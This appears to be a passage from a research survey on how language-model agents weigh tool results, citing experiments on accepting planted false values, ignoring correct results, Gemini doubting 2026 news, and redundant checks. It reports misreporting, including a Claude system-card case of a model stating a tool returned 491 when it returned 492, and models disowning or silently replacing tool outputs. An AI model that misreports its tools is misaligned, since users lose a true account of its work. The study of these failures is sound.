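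Small experiments suggest that Claude Opus 5 is not more likely to accept a claim just because it comes in a tool result. In *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, Bronder (2026) asked the model for an item's colour code and allowed it to abstain. When a tool result contained a false code, the model repeated it in 14 of 24 trials. When Bronder repeated the test four days later, it did so in 7 of 24. It never repeated the code when the same claim appeared in one of its own earlier messages. In a third experiment, Bronder told the model in advance to read two records, a tool result and a plain text right after it, and put the false code in only one of them. The model repeated the code in all 60 trials where the plain text contained it and in 57 of 60 where the tool result did. Its answers in this task may have depended on whether the instructions presented a text as material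 to use.

### Doubts that stayed in the reasoning

An agent that accepts a questionable result can still warn the user that something looks wrong. Yang and colleagues searched for such warnings in 25,659 answers that repeated planted content from web search or the code executor, and found them in 4.2%. Most of the warnings came from Muse Glimmer 30B, which warned the user in about half of its search answers. Without that model, the rate was 1.5%.

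Qwen3 models make their full reasoning available, and the reasoning before these answers often contained the correct value. When the smaller Qwen3 model adopted a false calculation, its reasoning mentioned a conflict in 87.9% of runs and contained the correct value in 73.0%. For the larger model, the figures were 96.0% and 64.2%. The smaller model warned the user in none of the 355 answers where it adopted a false calculation, and the larger one did so in 12 of 173.

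Other models are harder to judge because OpenAI and Google release only summaries of the reasoning. Summaries from the two small GPT-5.4 models mentioned a conflict in 4% to 15% of cases, but a summary can leave out doubts that appeared in the full reasoning. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 27 of the 43 available summaries from search tasks mentioned a conflict, but none of the 43 answers did. The model adopted a false answer 519 times in all, so those 43 cases may not be typical.

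The labels also overcount conflicts somewhat. They include remarks about rounding or formatting, and in a check, human readers rejected about one in six of the conflicts that the automatic judge found in search runs. A model can also write down the correct value and dismiss it. Even so, an agent whose reasoning contains the correct value can tell its user that two numbers differ.

Yang and colleagues also recorded the internal activations of three models just after the result of a calculation came back, using only runs in which the model went on to accept the number. From these activations, a simple statistical classifier could tell false results from true ones almost perfectly. One of several remedies they tried was to push the activations in the direction associated with false results, but this helped only partly.

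Kawada and Kellis observed the same difference between how models judge results and how they use them. They asked twelve models to check proposed solutions to logic problems, and in separate trials gave the models the same solutions as evidence while solving those problems. Models adopted between 93% and 100% of the wrong solutions that they had correctly rejected when asked to check. Because the trials were separate, the models may not have checked the solutions unless asked. The Qwen3 traces rule out this explanation for at least some of the false calculations.

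### An agent that nearly always agreed

*When the Tool Decides* (Wang and Vemuri, 2026) tested an agent with a tool that made many mistakes of its own, whereas a planted error makes the tool wrong every time. The tool was a graph neural network, a model that classifies items in a network partly by their links to one another. The task was to sort scientific papers into 40 subject classes, using a citation network of 169,000 papers. The agent, built on Qwen2.5-7B, read each paper's title and abstract and could call the tool for a prediction.

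The agent's final answer matched that prediction between 97.6% and 99.2% of the time, depending on the kind of paper. It matched the answer the same model gave without tools only 17% to 37% of the time. The agent could also request an anomaly score, and was told that a higher score meant the prediction was more likely to be wrong. It could make up to six calls, but in 83% of cases it made one call, took the predicted class and stopped.

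Agreement with the tool rose with model size, from about 60% at 1.5 billion parameters to 97% at 3 billion and 98% at 7 billion. An even smaller model agreed less, but only because it hardly managed to call the tool. In Yang and colleagues' study, larger models usually adopted fewer errors, but the two studies measure different things, since agreement includes all the cases in which the tool is right. The studies also barely overlap in model size. Yang and colleagues' smallest Gemma model has 12 billion parameters, while a model with 1.5 billion may disagree with a tool out of confusion.

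To measure how much accuracy the agent loses by deferring to the neural network, Wang and Vemuri compared three versions of the agent: one with the network, one that could look up the classes of neighbouring papers, and one without tools. They counted a paper as solvable if at least one version classified it correctly. The loss is the share of solvable papers minus the accuracy of the version with the neural network. The results depend on how many of a paper's neighbours in the citation network belong to its own class.

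| Neighbours in the same class | Agent with neural network | Agent with neighbour lookup | Agent without tools | At least one correct | Cost of deference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30% | 29% | 13% | 16% | 41% | 12 points |
| 30% to 70% | 44% | 40% | 20% | 62% | 18 points |
| 70% or more | 71% | 81% | 42% | 93% | 22 points |

With the 3-billion-parameter model, the drop in the bottom row grew to 12 points because the neural network stayed the same while the larger model got better at using the neighbours' classes. There was no clear change in the other rows.

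This measure overstates what better judgement could have gained. It picks the best of three answers in hindsight, and some of those will be best only by luck. Wang and Vemuri estimated that choosing between the versions using only signals available at the time could recover between a sixth and a third of the total shortfall. The version with the neural network also had no access to the neighbour lookup. It could only have worked unaided instead, which would have been far less accurate in every row. The unread anomaly score is better evidence of careless trust, provided the score was informative.

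The near-total agreement may also be specific to one model family. The instructions told the agent to gather evidence with tools before answering, which explains why it called the neural network but not why it almost always accepted the network's answer. Under similar instructions in English, Qwen2.5-7B still agreed with the neural network 98% of the time, while Mistral-7B agreed 53% of the time and OLMo-2-7B 60%. However, Mistral and OLMo classified only 32% and 36% of the papers correctly, compared with 49% for the neural network alone. On a second dataset, a network of Wikipedia articles about computer science, the Qwen agent again agreed at least 96% of the time, which lowered its accuracy by 3 to 23 points.

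### When siding with the tool is reasonable

Despite these results, deferring to a tool is arguably sensible. Calculators make fewer mistakes than mental arithmetic, and a search engine has newer information than a model's memory, so an agent that sides with such a tool in every disagreement will usually be right.

Kawada and Kellis give the standard by which to judge this. Let *y* be the agent's own answer and *v* the tool's. Before the call, the agent gives them probabilities q(y) and q(v). The tool is right with probability *r*, and ν is the chance that a faulty tool would return exactly *v* if *y* were true. By Bayes' rule, the odds of *v* against *y* after the call are

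q(v)/q(y) × r/(1 − r) × 1/ν

In one of their examples, a calculator returns 137 for 4 × 28 + 15, when the correct answer is 127. Suppose the agent has only glanced at the sum and gives 127 a 90% chance and 137 a 5% chance. The calculator is right 99% of the time, and when it fails on this sum, it returns 137 one time in ten. The odds are then 55 to 1 in favour of 137, so the agent should accept the wrong number even though its own guess was right. If the agent works through the sum and becomes 99.9% sure of 127, with a 0.05% chance for 137, the odds drop to about 1 to 2 and it should keep its answer.

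In a test like Yang and colleagues', the first agent would count as overriding a correct answer. Ignorance did not cause the errors counted in the override rate, because the model could answer those questions correctly in other runs. But the rate doesn't show how sure the model was, or whether it worked out its own answer once it had a tool. Two correct answers out of three is also a modest standard for knowing something. Calculators are almost always right, but the experiment falsified every result, so an agent that trusted them for that reason could not benefit from doing so. If a search tool gave plausible wrong answers to 2% of questions, an agent with an override rate of 56.4% would lose about 1.1% of the answers it knows.

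Some of these results are hard to defend even if the tool has usually been reliable. "11" is not a plausible name for a chancellor, whatever the tool's record, although agents rarely accepted that answer when they knew the right one. A bigger problem is that agents overrode only 22.7% of calculations that were wrong by a factor of two or more, when a rough estimate would have exposed many of these errors. An agent may be right to go with the calculator, but it should still tell the user about the other number it found.

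How reliable a tool has to be depends on how well the agent does without it. Kawada and Kellis derive the break-even point as

(G − P⁻)/(P⁺ − P⁻)

where G is the agent's accuracy without the tool, P⁺ its accuracy with correct results and P⁻ its accuracy with wrong ones. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blindly Trust It*, measured all three for agents that answered questions from Wikipedia, using a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with the correct answer. Qwen2.5-7B scored 44.8 with correct pages, 4.7 with misleading ones and 22.3 when searches returned no evidence. GPT-4o scored 65.8, 2.8 and 52.7. Putting these scores into the formula gives a break-even point of about 44% for Qwen and 79% for GPT-4o. A search tool that misled the agent on every third question would thus help the weaker model and harm the stronger one, as long as neither changed how much it trusted the tool.

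In those runs, the agent kept getting misleading pages whatever it searched for. When only the early results were misleading and later searches could return correct pages, Qwen's score recovered to 39.1. An agent that accepts a false result can therefore do much better if it keeps searching than if it stops.

A sensible agent would also rely less on a source with a poor record. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with a wrong hint from a source that the prompt described as correct 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. As the stated reliability rose from 20% to 90%, a Gemma model's susceptibility to the hint rose from 1.3% to 58.6%, and a Claude model's from 2.6% to 20.3%. A GPT model barely reacted, and a Qwen model followed the hint about a quarter of the time regardless of the source's stated reliability. Gemma's 58.6% is not necessarily the worst result,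 because following a source that is right nine times out of ten may be the correct choice for a model that is unsure of its own answer. Qwen's result is harder to justify because the model followed a source described as usually wrong about as often as one described as usually right.

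## Ignoring or rejecting correct results

Agents also make the opposite mistake of not using a correct result. In the shop, the tool correctly returns 140, but the customer gets a different answer. The agent may ignore the result and answer "about 40" from memory. It may openly reject the result, for instance by telling the customer that the 140 must be test data. Or it may silently replace the number and write "the database shows 40". The customer can ask someone to check the claim about test data, but has no reason to question a number that supposedly came from the database, and the switch is visible only in the log of the call.

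### How often models ignore a result

*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tests models on 1,000 tasks, 200 each from finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. Of these, 750 require a tool. The mock tools return invented values that differ from what a model probably remembers. In one example, the share price in the training data is probably about $180 and the tool returns $247.83, so an answer of $180 suggests that the model answered from memory. The other 250 tasks are controls, which come with the same tools but ask for something a model should explain directly, such as a financial concept.

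Each task has two steps. The model first reads the question and decides whether to call one of nine tools. If it makes a valid call, the harness supplies the invented value, and the model must then answer without further tool calls. It therefore can't check a value that looks odd.

Soni distinguishes four failures:

- **Tool skipped.** No valid call ran. This includes refusals and calls that the model wrote into its answer as plain text.
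- **Result ignored.** The model called the tool, but its answer does not reflect what came back.
- **Output fabricated.** The model called the tool and added invented details, such as a date that the tool never returned.
- **Unnecessary use.** The model called a tool in a control task.

Three raters label every answer. One is a rule-based program, which marks a result as ignored if the expected value is missing from the answer. The other two are language models, added because the program can't recognise a faithful paraphrase. Qwen3.5-397B works through a decision tree, while GLM-4.7 first looks for the passages that support a label. The final label is the majority's, or the program's if all three disagree. All three disagreed in 285 of 18,900 cases, and the two models outvoted the program in 8.4% of cases.

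Grok 4.3 scored highest of the 19 models in the main ranking, with clean tool use in 86.3% of the 750 tasks. Its lead over the next two, Grok 4.1 Fast and Qwen2.5-32B, is within the margin of error. The table shows nine of the 19 models. The last column is a percentage of the control tasks, and the others are percentages of the tasks that need a tool.

| Model | Clean use | Tool skipped | Result ignored | Output fabricated | Unnecessary use |
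|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 86.3% | 11.8% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 82.7% | 12.1% | 4.4% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 79.3% | 19.9% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3% | 15.6% | 4.4% | 0.7% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 79.1% | 14.2% | 5.5% | 1.2% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 79.0% | 18.6% | 2.0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 75.8% | 17.5% | 4.3% | 2.4% | 1.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.6% | 24.2% | 11.2% | 2.0% | 77.7% |
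| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.3% | 20.6% | 30.4% | 1.6% | 98.4% |

Most models lost far more points by skipping the tool than by ignoring its result. The median model ignored the result in 2.8% of tasks. Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-5.4 mini are only 0.2 points apart in clean use, but GPT-5.4 mini ignored about eight times as many results. Llama-3.1-8B was the only model that ignored results more often than it skipped the tool. It ignored 38% of the results it received, compared with 6% for GPT-5.4 mini and 2% for Grok 4.3.

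Llama-3.1-8B also called a tool in nearly every control task, so a model that calls tools readily may not use what they return. Model size doesn't explain the frequent tool calls, since Llama-3.1-70B answered 8.9% of the control tasks correctly without a tool, while Qwen2.5-72B, which is about as large, answered 98.0%.

### What counts as ignoring

Soni's label doesn't separate the three behaviours from the shop. The finance prompt includes an instruction to begin answers with "Per" and the tool's name, so a model that follows this format but gives a price from memory also attributes that price to the tool. The label also covers empty and generic answers, which may not involve distrust. For example, QwQ-32B got stuck repeating itself in 34 of the 1,000 tasks. The raters agreed only moderately on ignored results, with a score of 0.53 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

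By the program's count, and excluding the two Llama models, the median model ignored 12.2% of the results in finance and 0.7% in cybersecurity. Soni suggests that models remember plausible figures for share prices and company valuations, and may use them instead of the tool's. But the raters also agreed least in finance, so some of the 12.2% may be correct answers in an unexpected form.

The prompt probably kept all of these rates down. It includes an instruction, in capital letters, that it is extremely important to treat the tool's return as "ground truth", and a rule against substituting a remembered value even when the result is surprising. The low rates therefore show that most of these models follow such instructions. A shop's agent may not have them, and might ignore more correct results.

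### News from after the training data ended

The same prompt also gives the models a reason to believe the tool by stating that their training data are months or years old. A model can't tell from its training data how much time has passed since its training cutoff. When a search result contradicts the model's memory, either the result is wrong or the world has changed, and which seems more likely depends on the date the model assumes.

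Kawada and Kellis's formula for weighing a tool's answer against the agent's own shows how much the agent's assumed date matters. Suppose a search names a new head of a company. The search is right 95% of the time, and when it is wrong, it gives this particular name one time in twenty. An agent that knows its data are two years old might give the head it remembers a 64% chance of still being in office and this successor a 5% chance. The odds are then about 30 to 1 in favour of the search result. An agent that assumes its data ended yesterday might give the successor one chance in 10,000. The odds are then about 26 to 1 against the successor, so the agent rejects a true report. Its only mistake is the date, but that mistake will distort its judgement of every recent event it looks up.

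Google's Gemini models have made this mistake in public. In April 2025, a user of Google's developer forum described an early case in *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*. In its reasoning, the model had blamed a faulty system clock for the 2025 dates in the user's material. When the user asked what day it was, the model apologised but still described 3 April 2025 as about a year away.

In the best-known case, from November 2025, Gemini 3 refused to believe that the year was 2025 when the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried it a day before its release. According to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, it accused Karpathy of trickery and gaslighting. It had no internet connection at first, so it was rejecting its user's word rather than a tool result. Once it had access to live information, the tool results convinced it of the date, and it apologised. BusinessGhana's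 *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued* quotes the model describing its reaction as "a massive case of temporal shock".

*Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a blog post from February 2026, provides better evidence about tools. It quotes Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning after real searches. When the model was asked about the vice president hosting a radio and video show from the White House, its reasoning described the search results as "almost certainly simulated". When it was asked who led the Department of War, it found pages from 2026 that mentioned a second Trump term, and its reasoning treated them as satire or an alternate reality. It still named the right person. The post reports that the model nearly always reached a reasonable answer, but only after using a lot of time and text on the idea that the situation was hypothetical.

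In these cases, the model doubted the tool's results in its reasoning but still used them in its answer. Yang and colleagues saw Qwen3 models do the same with results that were false, so there the doubts were justified. The quoted passages come from a few queries by one user, so we can't tell from them how often Gemini's disbelief affected its answers. One passage suggests how it could. When the user asked for the most surprising events of 2026 so far, Gemini considered treating this as a request for a forecast written in the style of news.

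In the question about the vice president, the prompt gave the current date as 12 February 2026, and the model took this as a further sign of a test. Google nevertheless advises developers to include the date. Tabbit's *Google official structured prompting agent workflow* reproduces a template for a smaller model, Gemini 3 Flash, that gives the current year and the model's knowledge cutoff, January 2025. The cutoff may be more useful than the year, because it gives the model an innocent explanation for news it doesn't recognise.

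Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* describes a related problem, in which the model may fall back on its training when a developer supplies a premise that contradicts the facts, such as that crabs are fictional. This is often desirable, but it could also lead a model to reject a true report from 2026 that contradicts its training data. A commenter on the blog post suggests another possible cause, training against prompt injection. These attacks often work by making a model believe odd things about its situation, so a model that has learned to resist them might also resist odd news. Nobody has tested this explanation on Gemini.

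### A number changed without notice

The clearest case of a model replacing a tool's result without saying so comes from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the test report Anthropic published with the model. In one test, a tool returned 492 as the answer to a math problem. The correct answer was 491, and the model told the user that the tool had returned 491.

Anthropic's researchers first suspected deception because features linked to bugs and deception were active. A feature is a pattern in a model's internal activity that researchers associate with a concept. The team then traced which features had contributed to the answer and found two competing ones: "ends in 92", which came from the tool result, and "ends in 91", which came from a calculation the model had made while reading the question, before it called the tool. The second was stronger, so the model wrote 491. Anthropic concludes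 that the model drew on its earlier calculation and did not set out to deceive.

After the model wrote the number, features linked to deception became active again. The researchers had also trained a version of the model to describe such internal activity in words, and it described a response that was about to become deceptive. When they had the model reply as the user, it wrote messages such as "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?" Anthropic infers that the model recognised the discrepancy once it had written the number, but the model didn't correct its report.

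The user in this test got the right number but a false account of the tool. The user now believes that the tool works, and may rely on it for the next calculation without an agent that knows the answer. If the model's own calculation were wrong, the same competition between features could also lead it to replace a correct tool result. Anthropic describes a pattern in which the model typically gave the more expected result in place of a surprising one, but doesn't report in the card how often this happened.

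### Results that a model disowns

A model can also reject a result after using it. For example, a customer might ask whether the agent's figure of 140 is certain, and the agent apologises for making it up, although the database had just returned it. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview for this behaviour in April 2026, calling it "disclaiming tool results". The term covers falsely claiming to have invented information that came from a tool, and falsely claiming never to have received any tool results.

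In each test conversation, an investigator model plays the user, makes up tools and their results, and tries to provoke unwanted behaviour in the model under study. A judge model then scores the conversation on several dozen kinds of behaviour, on a scale up to 10. Mythos Preview went through about 2,300 such sessions, based on 1,150 scenarios. The system card shows the scores for disowned results only in a chart without numbers. Its text reports that Mythos Preview improved on earlier models on essentially all measures of safety and alignment, but doesn't discuss the measure for disowned results.

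The later system card for Claude Opus 4.8 doesn't include the measure in its corresponding list. There, Anthropic scores "situational hallucination", which means inventing the contents of files, tool results or earlier messages. That definition covers a model that invents a result of 85, but it doesn't clearly cover one that disowns a real result of 140.

On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) summarises about 4,100 sessions for Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026. The model did better than Sonnet 5 on seven of eight kinds of misleading behaviour, but the written summary gives no separate score for disowned results. The judge scores every behaviour in every session, including the many where that behaviour is unlikely to come up, so a score is not a failure rate, and Anthropic recommends the scores mainly for comparing models.

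### One habit with two effects

Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro both gave their own knowledge more weight than a tool's results. This helped Opus 4.6 avoid a wrong answer when it chose its own 491 over the tool's 492, but it led Gemini 3 Pro to doubt accurate pages from 2026 when it trusted its memory of 2024 over them.

Suppose an agent answers 1,000 questions about the news with a tool that is right 95% of the time, and the agent would be right 80% of the time on its own. If their mistakes are independent, the agent is right and the tool wrong on 40 questions, while the tool is right and the agent wrong on 190. Compared with always accepting the tool's answer, an agent that always keeps its own gains 40 correct answers and loses 190. If the questions are easy sums and the agent is right 99% of the time, it gains about 50 and loses about 10. A general instruction to be more sceptical of tools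 would therefore improve accuracy on the sums but reduce it on the news questions. Prompts that tell an agent to compare each result with its own knowledge can also lower accuracy when the tool is sound.

The two kinds of test also reward opposite responses to tool results. An agent that copied every tool result would never ignore one in ToolFailBench, but it would adopt every error that Yang and colleagues planted. If a tool returns a share price of $247.83 and the model remembers $180, the tool's figure could be a correct answer from ToolFailBench or an error planted by Yang and colleagues.

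An agent that only reports to someone can avoid part of the problem. For example, Soni's finance prompt lets the model add that a value looks unusual, as long as it reports the value first. An agent that places orders itself has to choose one number to act on.

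## Repeating checks that add no information

An agent that is unsure about a tool result can check it again before accepting or rejecting it. This makes sense if the second check might change what the agent does, but agents also check things they already know. Yin (2026), in *Redundant Checks Before Action*, studied this habit with a task in which a check could not reveal anything new and the instructions said so.

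### Inspecting a key before using it

The agent had to open the first of five doors in a simulation. It received a register of seven keys that showed which door each key belonged to and whether it was currently enabled. It also saw an older register, in which a different key was enabled for this door. One tool opened the door with a chosen key, and another inspected a key. According to the instructions, nothing would change during the task, an inspection would only repeat the current register, and the agent could open the door directly. Inspecting a key would therefore use one call without giving the agent new information.

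In 14 of 48 sessions, the agent inspected the enabled key first. The inspection gave the same information as the register, and the agent then opened the door with that key. In three of these 14 sessions, the agent had written that the key was enabled before inspecting it.

Yin then placed a short exchange before the same task, in which the user remarked that penguins are birds and the assistant replied "Understood." The agent inspected first in none of the 48 sessions after it. Four paragraphs about penguins had the same effect, whether they came in one message or in four. The door opened in all 192 sessions, so a test that recorded only whether it opened would have missed the change in inspection. For each layout of keys, the agent used the same key with the short exchange as without it.

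Nobody knows why the short exchange about penguins mattered. In 47 of 48 sessions with the exchange, the agent stated in its first reply which key was enabled, compared with 21 of 48 without it. Perhaps an agent that writes down the answer is more likely to act on it, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the agent had already stated the answer before three of the inspections.

In a follow-up experiment, either of two keys opened the door, and Yin changed only the order in which the agent saw its two tools. The agent inspected a key in 9 of 12 sessions when the inspection tool came first, and in 1 of 12 when the opening tool came first. In all 24 sessions, it opened the door with the key listed first in the register.

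Yin picked two pairs of sessions in which the agent had behaved differently under the two tool orders, and asked it to explain its first step. All eight replies gave a reason, but none mentioned the order of the tools. The agent cited caution when it had inspected first and the register when it had opened the door directly. It could hardly have known about the order's influence, because each session contained only one order and the effect is visible only by comparing sessions. Eight replies from four sessions are a small sample, but they are a reason not to assume that an agent's stated caution caused a check.

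A pointless check usually wastes only a little time, but in one version of the task it made some sessions fail. The agent had to pick one of two keys, open the door and carry the key with it, and either key would do. In 12 of 48 sessions, the agent asked to inspect both keys at once. The harness allowed only one call per turn, so it rejected the request and ended the session with the door still closed. All 12 requests came when the inspection tool was first in the list. The strict harness was partly responsible for these failures, but the agent succeeded in all 36 other sessions, where it acted without inspecting the keys.

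These experiments used one model, which the provider identified as deepseek-flash, with step-by-step reasoning switched off and prompts in Chinese. The rate of 14 in 48 didn't hold even in similar tasks. In three follow-ups with four doors to open, the agent made no inspections in 192 sessions, with or without penguins. Still, the results show that this model's decision to check can depend on things that don't affect whether the check is useful.

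### Searching on after the source has failed

An agent with a search tool usually has to find out that a check is pointless, whereas the agent at the door knew this from the start. One useless page is weak evidence that the tool has broken, since a better query might work, but each further useless page strengthens the case for giving up.

In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents respond to this growing evidence. Their questions required facts from two Wikipedia articles. For each question, the agent could search ten paragraphs, two of which contained the facts, and take up to eight actions, including the final answer. To simulate a broken tool, the researchers replaced search results with paragraphs from unrelated questions. Across six conditions, the tool worked throughout, failed throughout, recovered after one, two or three failures, or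 failed from the third result onwards.

If the six conditions are equally likely and the first result is a failure, the tool has a one in four chance of never recovering. That chance rises to one in three after two failures and one in two after three. After four failures, the tool cannot recover. The agents didn't know these odds, but a sensible agent would still become more willing to stop with each useless result.

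The agents recognised the failures. After each result, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the model in the copy whether the result had been useful, so the working agent never saw the question. Every agent whose judgments they recorded called the failing tool's results useless 97% to 100% of the time. Most also recognised good results, calling a paragraph with the needed facts useful 77% to 98% of the time. The exceptions were Qwen2.5-7B and Search-R1, a model trained to search.

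Most agents kept searching anyway. The second column of the table shows how often an agent gave an answer after it had judged five results in a row useless. The last two columns show its success rate across all six conditions, without and with a rule that forced it to answer at that point.

| Agent | Answered after five useless results | Success on its own | Success with forced answer |
|---|---|---|---|
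| Qwen2.5-7B | 3 of 122 | 19.2% | 23.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 of 282 | 26.3% | 32.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1 of 292 | 44.8% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 19 of 284 | 50.9% | 57.2% |
| Search-R1 | 29 of 165 | 40.3% | 42.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 of 284 | 50.1% | 59.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | not recorded | 63.2% | 65.3% |

Sonnet 5 was a partial exception. When its tool was permanently broken, it answered 69 of 100 questions without being forced to. Forcing an answer still raised its success rate on all 100 from 40% to 51%, although its gain across all six conditions was small enough to be due to chance.

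### Telling evidence from the clock

An agent that does stop may be responding to the useless results or just to the number of steps it has taken. The two are hard to separate when a tool fails from the start, because every step adds another useless result. For example, an agent that always answers at step six would appear to be responding to the failures.

Zhang and colleagues therefore compared different histories at the same step. Suppose an agent has seen five results. In one history it judged all five useless, and in another it judged the second useful and the fifth useless. The measure is

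Δ = P(answers | all results useless) − P(answers | latest useless, an earlier one useful)

If the agent answers in 40% of the first kind of history and 10% of the second, Δ is +0.30, and the run of useless results has made it more likely to stop. If its decision to stop depends only on how long it has been running, the two probabilities are equal and Δ is zero.

For the four Qwen and Llama models without help, Δ was between −0.11 and −0.02. A negative value isn't necessarily a mistake, since an agent that found something useful earlier may have enough to answer. To separate this effect from that of the run of useless results, the researchers also fitted a statistical model. For the three smaller models, each further useless judgment lowered the chance of answering by one or two percentage points, when it should have raised that chance.

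The researchers asked the agents for their estimates on a separate copy of the conversation, and found that a belief that another search would be worthwhile could not explain the agents' behaviour. Llama-3.1-8B's estimates favoured answering immediately at 595 points, but it did so at only 32 of them.

The original prompt didn't tell the agents that they had only eight actions or that an unanswered question counted as wrong. When the researchers added both facts, the three smaller models answered far more often, but mostly with their last permitted action. With a limit of 16 actions, they moved their answers to the sixteenth and roughly doubled their calls to the broken tool, without getting more questions right. Adding a price for each call made no further difference to these three. An instruction to stop after five useless results worked partly for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B, and not at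 all for the other two. Even showing a running count of useless results at every step didn't cause the smaller models to stop.

### Forcing an answer

The rule that worked was part of the harness, which removed the search tools after five useless judgments in a row, so the agent could only answer. This makes Δ positive by design (+0.33 to +0.37), so the higher success in the table is better evidence for the rule. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained the most. With a permanently broken tool, the rule applied on 284 questions, and the model answered 114 of them correctly from memory. Without the rule, it had given an answer to only one of these questions.

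Part of the improvement comes from making the agent answer at all, since an unanswered question scores zero. The researchers tested this by triggering the rule with random judgments that were "useless" as often as the model's own. The three smaller models did better with their real judgments, but only by 1.1 to 2.9 points, out of total gains of 2.6 to 6.4. For most of the models, agents told about the deadline succeeded about as often as agents under the rule, and with Qwen2.5-7B they succeeded more often. The rule's clearer advantage was fewer calls. With a limit of 16 actions and a permanently broken tool, the smaller models made 6.5 to 10.6 fewer calls per question under the rule than with a stated deadline.

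The threshold of five suits tools that recover after three failures or not at all. When the researchers let a tool recover after five failures, the rule stopped Qwen3-8B just too early and lowered its success rate by about 21 points, so the threshold would need adjusting for any real tool. The simulated failures were also easy to spot. When the tool instead returned paragraphs on the right topic but without the needed facts, the agents recognised 76% to 97% of failures and stopped somewhat more often, though still on at most 21% of questions after five useless judgments.

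Forcing an answer also helps only if the model could have learned it in training. Training data may include which band a singer belonged to, but not how many boxes are in a shop's warehouse now. After five failed stock lookups, the harness should let the agent report that it couldn't find the number, because an agent required to give a figure could make one up.

### Repeated calls and calls after the goal

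In some tasks, agents make further tool calls when they already have what they need. *CostBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes repeated calls, which use the same tool again after it has succeeded, from extra calls, which come after the agent has reached its goal.

One study tested ten models on 381 travel-planning tasks, such as choosing a restaurant that fits a customer's wishes. Each task had five steps. Some tools did one step for a price between 15 and 25, and others combined several steps for about the same total price as the separate tools. The agent saw all the prices and had to finish as cheaply as possible. In one run, Qwen3-14B selected a shop with its third call, then repeated the refining and selecting in three separate calls. In another, it called a tool to settle the customer's preferences, then a combined tool that settled them again before searching.

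The table shows the number of redundant calls for five of the models. The percentages are that number divided by the model's total successful calls. Overspending is how much more the model spent per task, on average, than the cheapest possible plan would have cost. The last column leaves out tasks with redundant calls.

| Model | Repeated calls | Calls after the goal | Share of successful calls | Overspending | Without redundant calls |
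|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 16 | 0 | 1.4% | 2.22 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 0 | 0.8% | 1.18 | 0.23 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1 | 7 | 0.6% | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 | 0 | 0.3% | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 2 | 0.2% | 0.31 | 0.02 |

Both kinds of redundant call were rare, and only Qwen3-14B and Gemini 2.5 Pro continued after reaching the goal. But these few calls caused most of the overspending. Excluding the affected tasks reduced overspending by about 90% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 95% for Gemini. The amounts are still small compared with the cost of a whole task, which is roughly 100. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and the test showed prices and required only about three calls per task, which made waste easy to avoid.

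Longer tasks give agents more chances to repeat calls. In *MEMTRACK*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) had agents answer questions about a simulated software company by reading its chat messages, work tickets and code. A language model classified about 21% of GPT-5's calls and 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's as redundant, meaning that they repeated an earlier call or asked for something an earlier call had already covered. In one run, a GPT-5 agent opened the same ticket with its 8th and 25th calls. Giving agents a memory tool to store what they had read didn't reduce the repetition.

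Some of these calls would be reasonable in a real office. An agent that lists the unread messages a second time might find new ones. Reading 50 messages first and then 100 can also be sensible, because the first 50 might have been enough.

The highest estimate depends even more on hindsight. *CARE-PO* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2026) examined 221 runs in which two Qwen3.5 models worked on GAIA, a set of research questions that require web searches, files and calculations. It found that 68% of all tool calls could be deleted or merged with a neighbouring call without losing the evidence for the answer. Nearly 83% of runs contained at least one such call. The rate was similar for the 9-billion-parameter and 27-billion-parameter models.

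However, only some of the removable calls were checks of facts the agent had already confirmed. Others were aimless searches, or single requests the agent had split into several. An unsuccessful search counts as removable in hindsight, but the agent may have had good reason to try it. An agent could therefore have recognised far fewer than 68% of the calls as pointless in advance. Ye and colleagues use the finding to train agents to make fewer calls.

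They also found that the most common kind of waste, calls that merely returned nothing new, was the least harmful. Exact repeats were more strongly linked to wrong answers. Some agents kept repeating a call until they reached the limit and never gave an answer. The repeats may be a symptom rather than the cause of these failures, since an agent that has nothing else to try is likely to fail anyway.

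### Checks that only confirm

Models also recheck their own work without calling a tool. In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to label these rechecks in the written reasoning of four open-weight models on mathematics problems. Between 85% and 95% of the rechecks confirmed the earlier result.

The shop's break-even error rate is about 2.2%, so a check can be worth its cost even if it nearly always confirms the count.

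A better test is to remove some of the checks and see whether accuracy falls. Long and colleagues did this by comparing each recheck with similar ones from earlier problems. If the earlier rechecks had rarely found errors, they inserted a short message telling the model to move on. This cut the text by up to 20.3% while accuracy stayed about the same. Many of these rechecks were therefore unnecessary. The agent at Yin's door is a clearer case, because its inspections could never have found an error.

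### What redundant checks cost

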